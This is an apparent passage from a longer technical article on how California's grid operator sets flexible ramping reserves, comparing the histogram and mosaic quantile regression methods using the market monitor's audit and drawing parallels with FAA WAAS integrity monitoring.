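The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's power grid. It has to match supply to net load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. To guard against errors in its net load forecasts, it reserves capacity that can quickly raise or lower output. This safety margin is called the flexible ramping product.

The relevant error is the difference between the forecast for the 15-minute market and the final forecast for the 5-minute market, which CAISO makes 45 to 55 minutes later. Until February 2023, CAISO set the reserve using what it calls the histogram method, which took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of recent errors in the same hour of the day as bounds. If the errors kept the same distribution, 95% of them would fall between these bounds.

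The newer method, mosaic quantile regression, lets the bounds depend on the current forecast. Quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile instead of the average that ordinary regression estimates. To estimate the 97.5th percentile, it penalises an error above the fitted curve 39 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so the best curve leaves about 2.5% of past errors above it.

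CAISO's *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (2023) describes the calculation. Using 180 days of data, CAISO first fits separate curves for extreme errors in demand, solar and wind, each as a quadratic function of its own forecast. It then adjusts the histogram bound by the difference between the curves' predictions and their usual values to get the mosaic variable. A final quantile regression relates this variable to past errors in net load. For example, if the histogram bound is 1,500 MW and the curves predict an extreme error 300 MW larger than usual today, the mosaic variable is 1,800 MW, and the final regression converts that into today's bound.

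The market can buy less than the full reserve when the full amount is too expensive. CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Tariff* (2026) caps the total cost of the reserve at the expected cost of the supply imbalances that would occur without it. For example, if the last megawatt of reserve has a 2% chance of preventing a shortage that costs $1,000 per megawatt-hour, it is worth at most $20. WAAS, by contrast, has to meet its integrity requirement even when that makes approaches unavailable.

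### What the market monitor found

CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring rebuilt the calculation and compared the two methods from February to September 2023, using the same 180-day samples for both. The table gives its results for the 15-minute product. The last column shows how far the error exceeded the bound, on average, when it did.

| Case | Method | Coverage | Average reserve requirement | Average excess |
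|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, all hours | Regression | 96% | 1,367 MW | 320 MW |
| Upward, all hours | Histogram | 97% | 1,510 MW | 310 MW |
| Downward, all hours | Regression | 96% | 1,243 MW | 465 MW |
| Downward, all hours | Histogram | 97% | 1,363 MW | 456 MW |
| Upward, evening peak | Regression | 95% | 1,765 MW | 424 MW |
| Upward, evening peak | Histogram | 96% | 1,801 MW | 375 MW |

The table counts each direction separately, so these figures should be compared with a target of 97.5%. If 4% of errors are above the upper bound and another 4% are below the lower one, only 92% are between them. The monitor uses a 95% target instead, which makes both methods look slightly too cautious. On this reading of the table, the regression's bounds were too narrow. At the evening peak, errors exceeded its upper bound about twice as often as intended.

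The new method also used the forecasts less effectively than its designers had hoped. Only 35% of its coefficients for the 15-minute product differed significantly from zero. The regression had about 514 observations for weekdays and 205 for weekends, but an extreme percentile depends mainly on the few largest errors, about 13 for weekdays and five for weekends. Before CAISO applied its caps, the calculated bounds ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW, many times the state's electricity demand.

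The monitor also found that CAISO had chosen the method using data in which the errors were calculated by subtracting the wrong forecast. The regression was also misspecified, because the same forecast appeared on both sides of an equation. The monitor recommended returning to the histogram method while CAISO developed a better model.

CAISO still used the regression in early 2026. Its *Western Energy Imbalance Market Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Metrics Report covering Q1 2026* (2026) gives the regression's coverage in a related test, which checks before each hour whether every area in a shared western market has enough flexible capacity. Coverage of both bounds together was 90% to 94% across the 23 areas and 92% in CAISO's own area. (The accompanying text gives the range as 84% to 95% without explaining the difference.) The histogram method would have covered 94% in CAISO's area.

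One cause is that the regression is trained on errors that develop over 45 to 55 minutes but tested on forecasts made up to 102.5 minutes ahead. Coverage falls towards the end of each tested hour, when the forecasts are oldest. Bounds that are too narrow in this test may still be adequate for the 15-minute reserve, so these figures do not directly measure the reserve's coverage.

By repeating its checks, the monitor also caught a fault that had returned. In some intervals, CAISO fitted the regression to one group of areas and applied it to another. In early 2024, this happened 8% to 20% of the time in the second interval of each hour. A repair in June 2024 reduced the rate to almost zero, but by March 2026 it had risen to 6%.

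### Speed, false alarms and independent checks

WAAS must respond to a failed bound within seconds, while the monitor published its review more than nine months after CAISO introduced the regression. The grid can usually tolerate a slower response than an aircraft on approach can, because it has other reserves. But it could detect failed bounds much sooner than it did. If 8% of errors fall outside bounds meant to miss 5%, the best possible running test needs about 570 independent observations to detect the problem while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The grid produces that many 15-minute errors in six days. However, CAISO found a correlation of 0.78 between neighbouring errors, so detection could take about seven weeks.

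False alarms in WAAS usually cause little disruption. One of its satellites broadcast 1,678 alerts in the last quarter of 2003, about 18 a day, most of which would only have widened the bounds for some aircraft. Shutting down vertical guidance is much more disruptive, because pilots have to use another landing aid or a less precise approach. Most errors during the October storm were well within the 50 m vertical limit, so many of the lost approaches would probably have been safe, but the system could not identify which ones.

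For the grid, a false alarm mostly costs money. If the monitor had wrongly flagged the regression as unreliable, returning to the histogram method would have required about 143 MW more upward reserve, an increase of 10%. Bounds that are too wide can also make an area fail the hourly test, which limits its imports unless it has agreed to pay a surcharge. In the first quarter of 2026, PacifiCorp West paid about $492,000 in surcharges and gained only 158 MWh of additional imports, according to CAISO.

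Neither audit is done by a fully separate organisation. The FAA operates WAAS, and one of its own technical centres checks the results. The market monitor is a department of CAISO, and it had to rebuild the regression from written specifications. The vendor that developed the model does not give CAISO the regression diagnostics. Both audits can compare the bounds with reliable outcomes, because the FAA uses receivers at known positions and CAISO later learns the final forecasts.

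### What a clean record can show

The 29 sites in the integrity table recorded about 215 million seconds of data, or 1.4 million approach-length segments, with no hazardously misleading information. If the segments were independent, these data would show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about two per million segments. The requirement is about 50 times stricter. Confirming that the system meets it would take 75 million segments without a failure, or more than 12 years of continuous data from all 29 sites.

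The segments are also far from independent, because a storm affects many sites at once. The quarter contained only two large storms. Even if each had a 78% chance of causing a failure somewhere, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in either. Counting failures therefore provides almost no evidence about the next storm.

The safety index is more informative because it measures how close the errors came to the bound. In both storms, the largest error at every site with data was less than half its protection level. The largest normalised error would have to more than double for the bound to fail in another storm. That could happen if the stations sampled the next disturbance poorly because of its shape, so the argument that the bound will hold still depends on the physics and on the tables of past storms. Checking updated tables against the storms that engineers used to build them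 would be a weaker test than the one in 2003.

California's record can show whether a 95% bound holds about as often as it should, because such a bound should fail nearly five times a day. The record provides much less evidence about the extreme errors that could exhaust the grid's other reserves. An error that occurs once in 10,000 intervals appears only three or four times a year, and the mix of solar, wind and demand may change before there are enough cases to estimate its frequency.
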